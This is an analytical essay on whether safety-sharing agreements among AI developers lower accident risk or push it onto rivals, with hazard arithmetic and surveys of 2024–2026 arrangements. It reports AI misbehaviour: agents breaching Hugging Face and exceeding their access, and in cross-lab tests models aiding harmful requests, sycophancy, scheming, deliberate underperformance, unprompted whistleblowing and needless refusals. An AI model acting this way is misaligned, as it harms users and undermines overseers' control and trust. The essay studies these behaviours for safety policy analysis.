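# Do safety-sharing agreements among AI developers reduce accident risk or shift it to rival blocs?

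## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In a safety-sharing agreement, competing AI developers exchange safety knowledge (vulnerabilities, incidents, test results and methods) while each still decides what to build and when. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that then had six large American technology companies as members, announced one in March 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026), and the three companies were planning their own standards body, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026).

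All of these groups leave out some developers, whose models can also cause accidents. The question is therefore whether an agreement among some developers makes a serious AI accident less likely overall. The gain could disappear if members use the added safety to develop AI faster, if outsiders speed up, or if rivalry between companies becomes rivalry between groups of companies.

Accident risk is the probability that an AI system causes serious harm that its developer did not intend. This excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to write malicious code. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites an argument by Zwetsloot and Dafoe that sorting dangers into accidents and misuse hides how a technology can create risk by changing the incentives around it. That seems right, and competition among AI developers is a good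 example. But the definition still covers the accidents that such competition makes more likely.

### How one developer's accident reaches the others

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports both the breach and a later lawsuit by California against OpenAI; the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. Economists call harm to someone who had no part in the decision a negative externality. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect many of the potential harms from AI to fall on third parties in this way, sometimes outside the country where the developer built the system.

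Rival developers have some more particular reasons to worry. Models from separate companies may process information in similar ways and so have weaknesses in common, as Bengio and colleagues point out, which makes a failure at one company a warning about the rest. The public may not bother to tell the companies apart, either. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought that developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash from the public and from regulators. (Three Mile Island is the Pennsylvania nuclear plant whose partial meltdown in 1979 damaged the standing of the whole American nuclear industry, and not only that of the plant's owner.)

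The extreme case is a loss of control over a very advanced system. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise assume that a single disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms in their model. Neither paper tries to show that this would happen, and the Hugging Face breach was nothing like such a catastrophe. But if the assumption is even roughly true, every developer has a selfish reason to care how careful the least careful one is.

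### Why developers who want safety may buy too little of it

A developer that speeds up raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin its rivals as well as itself, but it doesn't count their losses when deciding how careful to be. In Gan's model, each laboratory weighs only its share of the hazard that its speed adds, and it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. Developers don't count the public's losses either. Liability law could make them count some of these, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and Askell and colleagues suspect that developers will therefore give too little weight to the very largest disasters.

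Askell and colleagues illustrate the race with companies that each value first place above second, and second above third. If one company moves money from testing to speed, its expected place improves and everybody else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Once they all have, they hold roughly the places they started with, but each has a more dangerous system. This can happen even if every developer cares about safety, as long as each believes, in the words of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), that slower development "would leave them at a strategic disadvantage". Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure between countries and between companies, where one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

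This argument depends on a large advantage from arriving first, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better than the pioneer. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from getting to market early too, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation and liability already make drug companies pay for most of their failures, which AI developers mostly don't yet. So they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios and make no forecast.

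Fear of a common disaster can also have the opposite effect. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms facing such a threat. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Firms in that position already believe the danger is real, but they need some reason to believe that the other side will stop too.

A safety-sharing agreement makes safety easier to achieve, because several developers can use what one learned from its own mistakes. It does not change the reward for arriving first, and each developer still ignores other people's losses when weighing risks.

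### Sharing is not slowing

A pacing agreement limits how fast its members develop capabilities. A safety-sharing agreement need not include such a limit, but people easily confuse the two, perhaps because both are called "cooperation on safety". Felstead separates them in a table of ways laboratories might work together, with one row each for exchanging incident reports, exchanging methods, testing one another's models, and agreeing to pause development once a system crosses some danger threshold. A company could agree to the first three without limiting how fast it trains its next model.

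The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, contains several safety commitments but, as Gan observes, no limit on the speed of development. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee and regular meetings where the companies set safety standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the signatories accepted in December for the controls, the auditor and the board review.

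Even developers that share every vulnerability they find still have separate interests and want to beat each other to the next model. Askell and colleagues state that developers can agree not to compete on safety investment while still competing in research and development. Felstead is more hopeful, and suggests that collaboration will leave each laboratory invested in the others' commitment to safety. That could happen, but exchanging test results would not by itself ensure it.

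A bloc is a group of developers that cooperate with each other and compete with another group. A bloc can include states as well as their developers. A safety-sharing group may never become a bloc if the companies outside it don't form their own group or if its members still see each other as their main competitors.

### Measuring the danger

Adding up risk across several developers takes a little mathematics. Hazard is the rate at which an accident occurs, given that none has occurred yet. It can change from month to month, as models get stronger or safeguards improve. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of at least one accident in that period is

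P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month that lasts a year, which makes H = 0.12 and the probability of an accident about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because an accident in December can only be the first if there were none from January to November.

In a simple example, developers A, B and C belong to a safety-sharing agreement and D does not. Each member has a cumulative hazard of 0.2 over some period of development, and D, who is less careful, has 0.4. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured a real developer's hazard, and even the figures in Gan's much more elaborate model describe a scenario and are not estimates.

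Hazards add, so H = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the probability that at least one of the four developers has a serious accident is 63.2%. Adding their individual probabilities (18.1% for each member and 33.0% for D) would give about 87%, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which two developers both have an accident. Now suppose the agreement works very well and halves each member's hazard, while all four developers continue at the same speed as before.

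| | A | B | C | D | Total H | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 63.2% |
| Members share, nobody reacts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 50.3% |

Halving the hazard of three of the four developers lowers the probability of at least one accident by about 13 percentage points. The size of the reduction depends a good deal on the hazard of D, the developer outside the agreement. If D's hazard were 2.0 instead of 0.4, the same improvement by A, B and C would lower the probability by only 2.6 points, from 92.6% to 90.0%. Adding the hazards also assumes that the four developers' accidents are independent. If A and B share a hidden flaw, either both or neither will probably have an accident, and the sum somewhat overstates the chance of at least one.

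### Four effects and their sum

The second row of the table is what an agreement would do if nobody reacted to it. People do react, so the full change in cumulative hazard has four parts:

ΔH = change in members' hazard at unchanged speed + speed offset + displacement + diffusion.

The first part is the point of the agreement, and in the example it is −0.3.

The speed offset is the part of this gain that is lost because developers respond to it by moving faster. If A feels safer and cuts its testing from six months to four, it has traded some of the new safety for an earlier release. Whether moving faster adds hazard is an empirical question, however. In Gan's model, a slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends more months exposed to the dangers of its current level. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure.

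Displacement is a rise in hazard that the agreement itself causes outside the group. The agreement is responsible if D speeds up because the members' safer products are winning over its customers, but not if D speeds up because it has found a rich investor. Some experimental evidence supports taking displacement seriously. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though they were playing a stylised game without the lawyers and board that a company has. The effect could also be zero or negative. In Gan's model, when one laboratory restrains itself, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each of them already has to lose.

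Diffusion is the spread of knowledge across the group's boundary. Safety diffusion and capability diffusion tend to have opposite effects. In safety diffusion, D learns how the members fixed a dangerous flaw and fixes its own, which lowers its hazard. In capability diffusion, D learns how to build a stronger model, which probably raises its hazard. A single document could do both, such as a report that explains a weakness by describing the model's training in detail. As with displacement, only the additional spread caused by the agreement counts. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, its capabilities spread with or without an agreement, so that spread is excluded.

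Displacement and diffusion both concern outsiders, so the same harm could be counted twice unless the two are separated by cause. A change in D's hazard counts as displacement if D is reacting to a change in the competition, and as diffusion if it comes from something D has learned.

Total risk falls only if the four parts sum to less than zero. In the example, the agreement reduces total risk only if the last three parts sum to less than 0.3.

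### Two things that "shift" can mean

When critics say that an agreement merely shifts risk, they may mean that hazard has moved from some developers to others. Suppose that A, B and C each cut their hazard from 0.2 to 0.1, and that D raises its hazard from 0.4 to 0.7 trying to keep up with them. The total is back at 1.0 and the probability at 63.2%, yet the agreement would look successful to its members because each had halved its own hazard. If D's hazard rose only to 0.5, the shift would be partial. The total would be 0.8, and the agreement would still have done some good. The total, H, doesn't measure how bad each accident would be. If an accident at D would do far more damage than one at A, then moving hazard from A to D is a loss even if H stays the same.

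The word can also mean that competition has moved from a contest among firms to one between groups. This need not raise the risk of an accident. D may already be going as fast as its computers allow, so it couldn't speed up in response to a new bloc. Or it may copy the members' precautions so as not to look reckless beside them. One could even argue that a contest between two groups should be calmer than one among four firms, because laboratories in Gan's main model race harder when there are more of them. But this helps only if the members of a group stop racing each other, which a safety-sharing agreement doesn't require. It is just as easy to argue that a bloc would raise the risk. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may find it harder to give up speed for safety when they believe that other countries aren't doing so, and a bloc that keeps its safety work to itself could strengthen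 that belief among its rivals.

None of these stories changes accident risk unless at least one developer's hazard changes. If A, B and C come to regard D as the common enemy, but nobody builds faster or tests less as a result, the four hazards stay at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability of an accident stays at 50.3%.

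## Which developers share safety knowledge, and with whom

Real AI developers divide less neatly than A, B, C and D did in the example. Between December 2024 and November 2026 they entered at least seven safety arrangements, and OpenAI and Anthropic each belong to five of them. Only some of these arrangements involve exchanging safety knowledge. In the others, each company mostly makes promises about its own conduct.

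### Parallel promises in Seoul and China

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but the start-up Zhipu was the only Chinese one. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds the two documents very similar. In both, companies promise to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find severe dangers), be open about what the models can and can't do, and organise themselves internally for security.

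The Seoul signatories also agreed to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese commitments focus more on protecting data and infrastructure and, unlike the Seoul text, include a line on open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wants AI to boost its economy.

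Neither document is legally binding, but the Chinese one has government backing. The think tank that announced it belongs to China's industry and information technology ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that led the work. Singer points out that the same alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably expect its voluntary promise to become a requirement.

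A company could keep all of these promises without telling a competitor anything, so neither set of commitments is a safety-sharing agreement. But some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. If so, two groups of companies with almost no members in common arrived at similar rules without any agreement between them. (Singer counts sixteen newcomers among the seventeen Chinese signatories, which implies that Zhipu signed both.)

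### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information, but its members didn't sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. At the time, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the year before the agreement, the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what competitors could tell one another and what legal protection they would need, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

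The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities**, weaknesses and exploitable flaws. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, such as a group of attackers or the technical traces that they leave.
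- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. Examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

Most of these examples concern misuse, where someone intends harm or at least intends to break the rules, such as by jailbreaking a model to get a weapons recipe. Only model autonomy bears directly on accidents. Knowledge about misuse can still help prevent accidents, since a flaw that an attacker can exploit may also show up without one. But the oldest and most formal exchange among the leading American developers is aimed largely at misuse.

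All six members of the Forum signed the agreement, but disclosure is voluntary, so a company that finds an embarrassing flaw in its own model may keep it quiet. Only members can take part in the exchange. In early trials, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Both companies published that work, so the trials are weak evidence of whether members will share information they would rather not publish.

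The three categories do not cover past accidents or methods for making models safer. Accidents may get more attention in future. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists a progress update from February 2026 and a brief from May 2026 on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each gave the other access through its public API and relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests.

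Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, started from 250 prompts, invented extreme situations and played them out with the model under test. Another instance of Claude then scored the transcripts, almost always blind to which company's model it was judging. The misuse scores, for example, average about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns.

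No model from either company turned out to be badly misaligned, but all of them did something worrying in at least some of the simulations:

- **Misuse.** GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events or building spyware, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious.
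- **Sycophancy**, or excessive agreement and praise. This appeared to some degree in every model except o3, according to the summary of the results. In its more extreme form, a model would at first question a user's apparent delusions and then, after a few more turns, start to encourage them.
- **Whistleblowing.** All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, though nobody had told them to. They did so only in the face of what looked like clear evidence of extreme harm.
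- **Needless refusals.** In these deliberately extreme scenarios o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4 in fewer than 1%.

Whistleblowing belongs on the list, even though it may look like a virtue, because a model might misread the situation or be tricked, and then act against its operator's wishes for no good reason. That would be an accident in the sense used here.

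OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety and misalignment tests on Anthropic's models. Some tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming, and that the average across all the models was below 25%. The scenarios were artificial and extreme, so these rates don't show how often the models scheme in ordinary use. Some models performed badly on purpose to avoid a penalty. The Claude models did well on instruction hierarchy, the ability to put an operator's instructions above a user's when they conflict.

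Bowman and colleagues found that o4-mini, a reasoning model, did worse than o3 on misuse, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. VentureBeat's summary of the joint result therefore slightly oversimplifies it by saying that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks while general chat models were open to misuse. Bowman and colleagues also warn against precise comparisons between the companies. Anthropic knew its own models better and had more access to them, and it couldn't use any test that required reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning.

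Anthropic reports that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's findings, and that testing OpenAI's models improved its tools. This is believable, but Anthropic was a participant and gives no figure for how much the exercise improved safety. The exercise also covered only models already on sale. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes the companies as opening up "closely guarded" models, but any paying programmer could already use them, though not with the filters relaxed. Sharing an unreleased model would have been a much bigger step, and testing one could have changed what the developer released.

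Both companies published their findings, so a developer in Paris or Hangzhou could learn from them as easily as one in San Francisco. Anthropic also released some of its testing materials for other developers to use. The Forum's agreement has more members, but they share information only with each other.

Bowman and colleagues called the exercise a pilot. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued that such cooperation was becoming more important now that millions of people use AI every day.

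### New groups after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Within days, Nvidia and roughly two dozen other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include Hugging Face, Microsoft, Cisco and Intel, as well as companies better known for using AI than developing it, such as Visa and BlackRock.

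The alliance's members contribute security software. Microsoft gave PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon gave a language for writing rules about who may do what on a computer system. A week after its launch, the alliance also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which an organisation could confidentially report an AI security incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the report, notify anyone affected and look for failures that recur across its membership.

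SAFE suits accidents better than the Forum's three categories do because it explicitly covers misbehaving agents and near misses. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked outside organisations during internal tests, had not joined when SiliconANGLE reported on the proposal, and neither had Google. In October, Tech.eu found that all three were still missing from the alliance's list, as was Meta.

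A journalist asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the alliance was only symbolic. He replied that its success depended on its participants and pointed to how many there were. The number of members is weak evidence that the alliance is more than symbolic, since a member can sign up and report nothing. Weatherford also said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, so a company may be missing from the list without having chosen to stay out.

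The three large developers outside the alliance were also cooperating, according to OpenAI. On 15 September its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an exemption from antitrust law, Claims Journal reported. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment, and OpenAI's account, the only public one, doesn't specify what the three companies share. Lehane described the cooperation as safety work and announced no limit on how fast any of them would develop AI. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, which OpenAI's chief executive quickly endorsed, but by Lehane's account the companies were already working together by then.

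These talks may produce a standards body. OpenAI mentioned such a plan on the same day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and are modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its rules would cover required pre-release tests for models, incident reporting and the approval of independent auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

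The authority was still a plan in early December 2026. Most of what is public about it comes from unnamed sources cited by The Information, which reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. No reliable news report had announced a launch by 4 December. Nobody had explained how the authority would enforce its standards or whether other developers could join. Both matter because an incident-reporting standard that smaller developers also follow could lower their hazard too, while one that only the three founders follow would not change D's hazard in the earlier example.

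### Promises with governments in the room

Two weeks after Lehane's disclosure, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Most of its terms concern each company's own conduct, but its regular meetings on standards might become a way to share safety knowledge.

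On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to several deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. According to CNA, the White House wants controls that keep models from reaching digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", a description that closely fits the Hugging Face breach. The deadlines do not require a company to share its auditor's findings with the other five.

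Signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security, which French President Macron hosted on 9 November, agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also agree to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress test results. Non-signatories could also use this material. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training. These mechanisms do not limit how fast a company trains its next model.

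The Paris text is much weaker on incidents. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, including between AI companies, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company could explore such a mechanism and still decide against it. BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports a similar complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, and observes that the text sets no shared limits on risk.

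Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list, a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI. Some of this difference is probably due to late signatures, because the declaration remains open for signing. The wording also differs slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version name verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China are on neither list, though the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

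### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement and date | Members | What they share or promise | Binding? | Limit on speed? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese safety commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek | Promises on testing, openness and security | No, but a ministry backs them | No | Developers outside China |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Signed, but each disclosure is voluntary | No | All non-members |
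| Joint evaluation, June to August 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Test results, which both published | A single exercise | No | Other developers as testers, nobody as readers |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, 27 July 2026 | More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face | Security tools and, if SAFE goes ahead, incident reports | Voluntary | No | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
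| Three-company cooperation, disclosed 15 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Unspecified safety work | Terms not public | None announced | All other developers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Powers not settled | None announced | Government; other developers' place unclear |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, audits, joint meetings on standards | No | No | Amazon, Microsoft, all foreign developers |
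| Paris call, 9 November 2026 | Nine or ten companies, with six to nine governments | Evaluation findings, early warnings | No clear enforcement | No | Google, Meta; the American and Chinese governments |

No developer in the table has publicly accepted a limit on how fast it builds, so the fifth column matters most for the speed offset.

### Where the memberships overlap

Judging by the membership lists, the companies don't divide very well into a closed-model camp around OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and an open-model camp around Nvidia and Hugging Face.

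| | Forum | Three-company cooperation | Alliance | Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Nvidia | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Hugging Face | no | no | yes | no | yes |
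| Mistral | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Any two of these five groups share at least one member, except the three-company cooperation and the alliance. Those two are linked through the Forum, which includes Microsoft and Amazon from the alliance and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the cooperation. The line between open and closed models is not very sharp either. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI and Google also signed the open letter that led to the alliance, which urged the White House to support open-source AI, according to earlier reporting that Tech.eu cites.

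The dates also don't suggest that one group formed to oppose another. The Chinese commitments came three months before the Forum's agreement, so they can't have been a response to it, and they borrowed from a Western document. The alliance formed before anyone had disclosed the three-company cooperation. If Lehane's "several weeks" means since August, the three companies could in principle have been reacting to the alliance, but the Hugging Face breach gave both groups an obvious reason to form that summer.

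The Forum's members and the accord's signatories are all American, and no Chinese company appears on either published list for the Paris call. The clearest link between Chinese developers and the rest is Zhipu, which signed commitments in Seoul and in China. Both cover Zhipu's own conduct and provide no channel for exchanging what it learns.

Even Western groups with members in common don't necessarily share knowledge with each other. If Microsoft hears about a dangerous flaw through the Forum, it can repair its own models, but the Forum's rule against sharing information with non-members should stop it from warning Hugging Face or Mistral through the alliance. Microsoft can give the alliance its own tools and findings, but it would probably need Anthropic's permission to share anything it learned from Anthropic in confidence.

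## How pooled safety knowledge lowers accident risk among members

The earlier example assumed that an agreement halves the hazard of A, B and C. To come close to that, the members of a real agreement would have to learn from one another. According to Felstead, sharing incidents keeps one company's mistake from happening again at another, exchanging methods avoids redundant work, and testing one another's models can reveal blind spots peculiar to one laboratory.

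### From one member's flaw to everyone's repair

Suppose A discovers that its agents can reach the internet from a test environment that should have no connection. A finds the cause and tells B and C, who look for the same fault in their own environments. If B has it, B can copy A's repair. B and C can also add A's test to their routine checks, in case someone later reintroduces the fault while rebuilding the system.

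Developer A's knowledge of a fault helps prevent an accident at developer B only if A notices the fault and reports it, and B recognises from the report that its own system is affected and repairs it. A may keep quiet about a fault it has noticed, and B may put off the repair until after the next release. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole process works only 41% of the time.

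Delay matters too. Suppose n developers have the same flaw, and each would have an accident because of it at a rate of λ per month. If τ months pass between the first accident and the repairs at the other developers, the expected number of others that have the accident too is

R = (n − 1)(1 − e^(−λτ)).

With four developers and λ = 0.1 (an invented figure), a delay of a year leads to 2.1 repeats on average, three months to about 0.8, and two weeks to about 0.15. The delay τ runs from the accident rather than from the report, so it includes the time the first developer takes to notice that anything went wrong.

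A 1974 airline crash shows what can happen when a safety warning doesn't reach other companies. That autumn, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington at night and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA gives this crash as one reason for its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which since 1976 has let crews from any airline report their mistakes in confidence.

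United's crew had a near miss that offered the same lesson as the crash without killing anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for handling near misses separately from serious incidents. It defines incident reporting as formal notice to an authority after an event that meets some threshold, and information sharing as a continuing exchange that needs no such trigger. The brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings, partly because a very broad duty to report could discourage companies from mentioning them at all.

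### Shared research and outside testing

If three companies each spend a year working out how to detect a model that hides its intentions, two of them could probably have studied something else. Sharing results frees that effort, but accident risk falls only if the companies spend it on another safety problem. Some duplication is also worth keeping, because two teams that reach the same result independently are less likely to be wrong than one team whose result everybody copies. If two companies adopt the third's test without checking it, any dangerous behaviour the test misses at the third will get past them as well, and accidents at the three companies become more closely correlated.

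Testing by a competitor can find a flaw before it causes an accident. It can also correct a developer's false confidence. Askell and colleagues warn that a company which wrongly thinks its system is safe will spend too little on precautions. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so even a model's developers may misjudge it. An outside team brings different tests and doesn't share the developer's assumptions about what needs testing. Anthropic says it benefited in this way when it exchanged tests with OpenAI in 2025.

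These three channels burden companies in different ways. An incident report needs no new research, because the accident has already happened, but it can embarrass the company that sends it. A research result is much less embarrassing but may have cost millions of dollars to produce. Outside testing takes staff time at both companies and requires the developer to open its model to a rival.

### Accidents that sharing cannot prevent

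Sharing can't help with a flaw that no member has noticed, and learning from past accidents can't prevent the first accident of its kind. If that first accident is a catastrophe that destroys every laboratory's stake, as Gan's model assumes, its lessons would come too late. Only near misses and tests could give members anything useful to share before such a catastrophe.

Many accidents also have causes specific to one developer. A mistake in how C grants permissions to its own agents may have no counterpart at A or B. Sometimes the developer already knows about the danger. If B understands a flaw but releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to release one, another report from A won't give B the time or willingness to fix it.

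### The case for cooperating

For Askell and colleagues, the way out of the race on safety is for developers to cooperate. By this they mean that each keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, with the understanding that others will do the same. They list five conditions that make this more likely:

- The developers trust one another.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
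- A developer that cooperates loses little if the others don't.
- A developer gains little by failing to return the others' cooperation.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

They also propose that developers work together on shared research and engineering problems and open more of their work to appropriate oversight. A safety-sharing agreement could do some of both.

Such an agreement meets several of the conditions fairly well. A company that reports a new jailbreak usually loses little if nobody reports one back. The Hugging Face breach also gave developers a good idea of what they stand to lose together. The fourth condition is more doubtful, because a member that reads every report but never writes one gets nearly all the benefit.

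The Frontier Model Forum keeps its information exchange narrow so that reports reach the people building defences against the danger described, and so that those people aren't overwhelmed by reports of little relevance. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as to improve tests, safeguards, threat detection or incident plans. This restriction matters to a company that might otherwise worry about giving a rival free help with its products.

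According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security across its member companies. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* is slightly more specific. Members exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum used the agreement to develop material for handling dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose in biology or computer security. Neither document gives the number of reports or repairs, or any measure of how often a repaired flaw had caused trouble before. They are decent evidence that members share information, but they don't establish how much any member's risk fell, and the Forum is not a neutral judge of its own programme.

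### Free-riding and silence

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as economists do, as something that is available to everybody and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Safety knowledge inside a closed group isn't used up either, but it is "excludable", which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains as meaning that someone can restrict a good to particular consumers. The group can withhold its reports from non-members, but all members receive the same reports whether or not they contribute.

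*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that share security knowledge. Each company spends less on its own security once it can use what others have learned. Total security may rise or fall, depending on how useful the shared information is compared with the spending it replaces. Each company can at least get the level of security it would have chosen alone for less money. But unless something rewards or enforces sharing, each is also tempted to break the agreement by withholding its own findings while using everyone else's.

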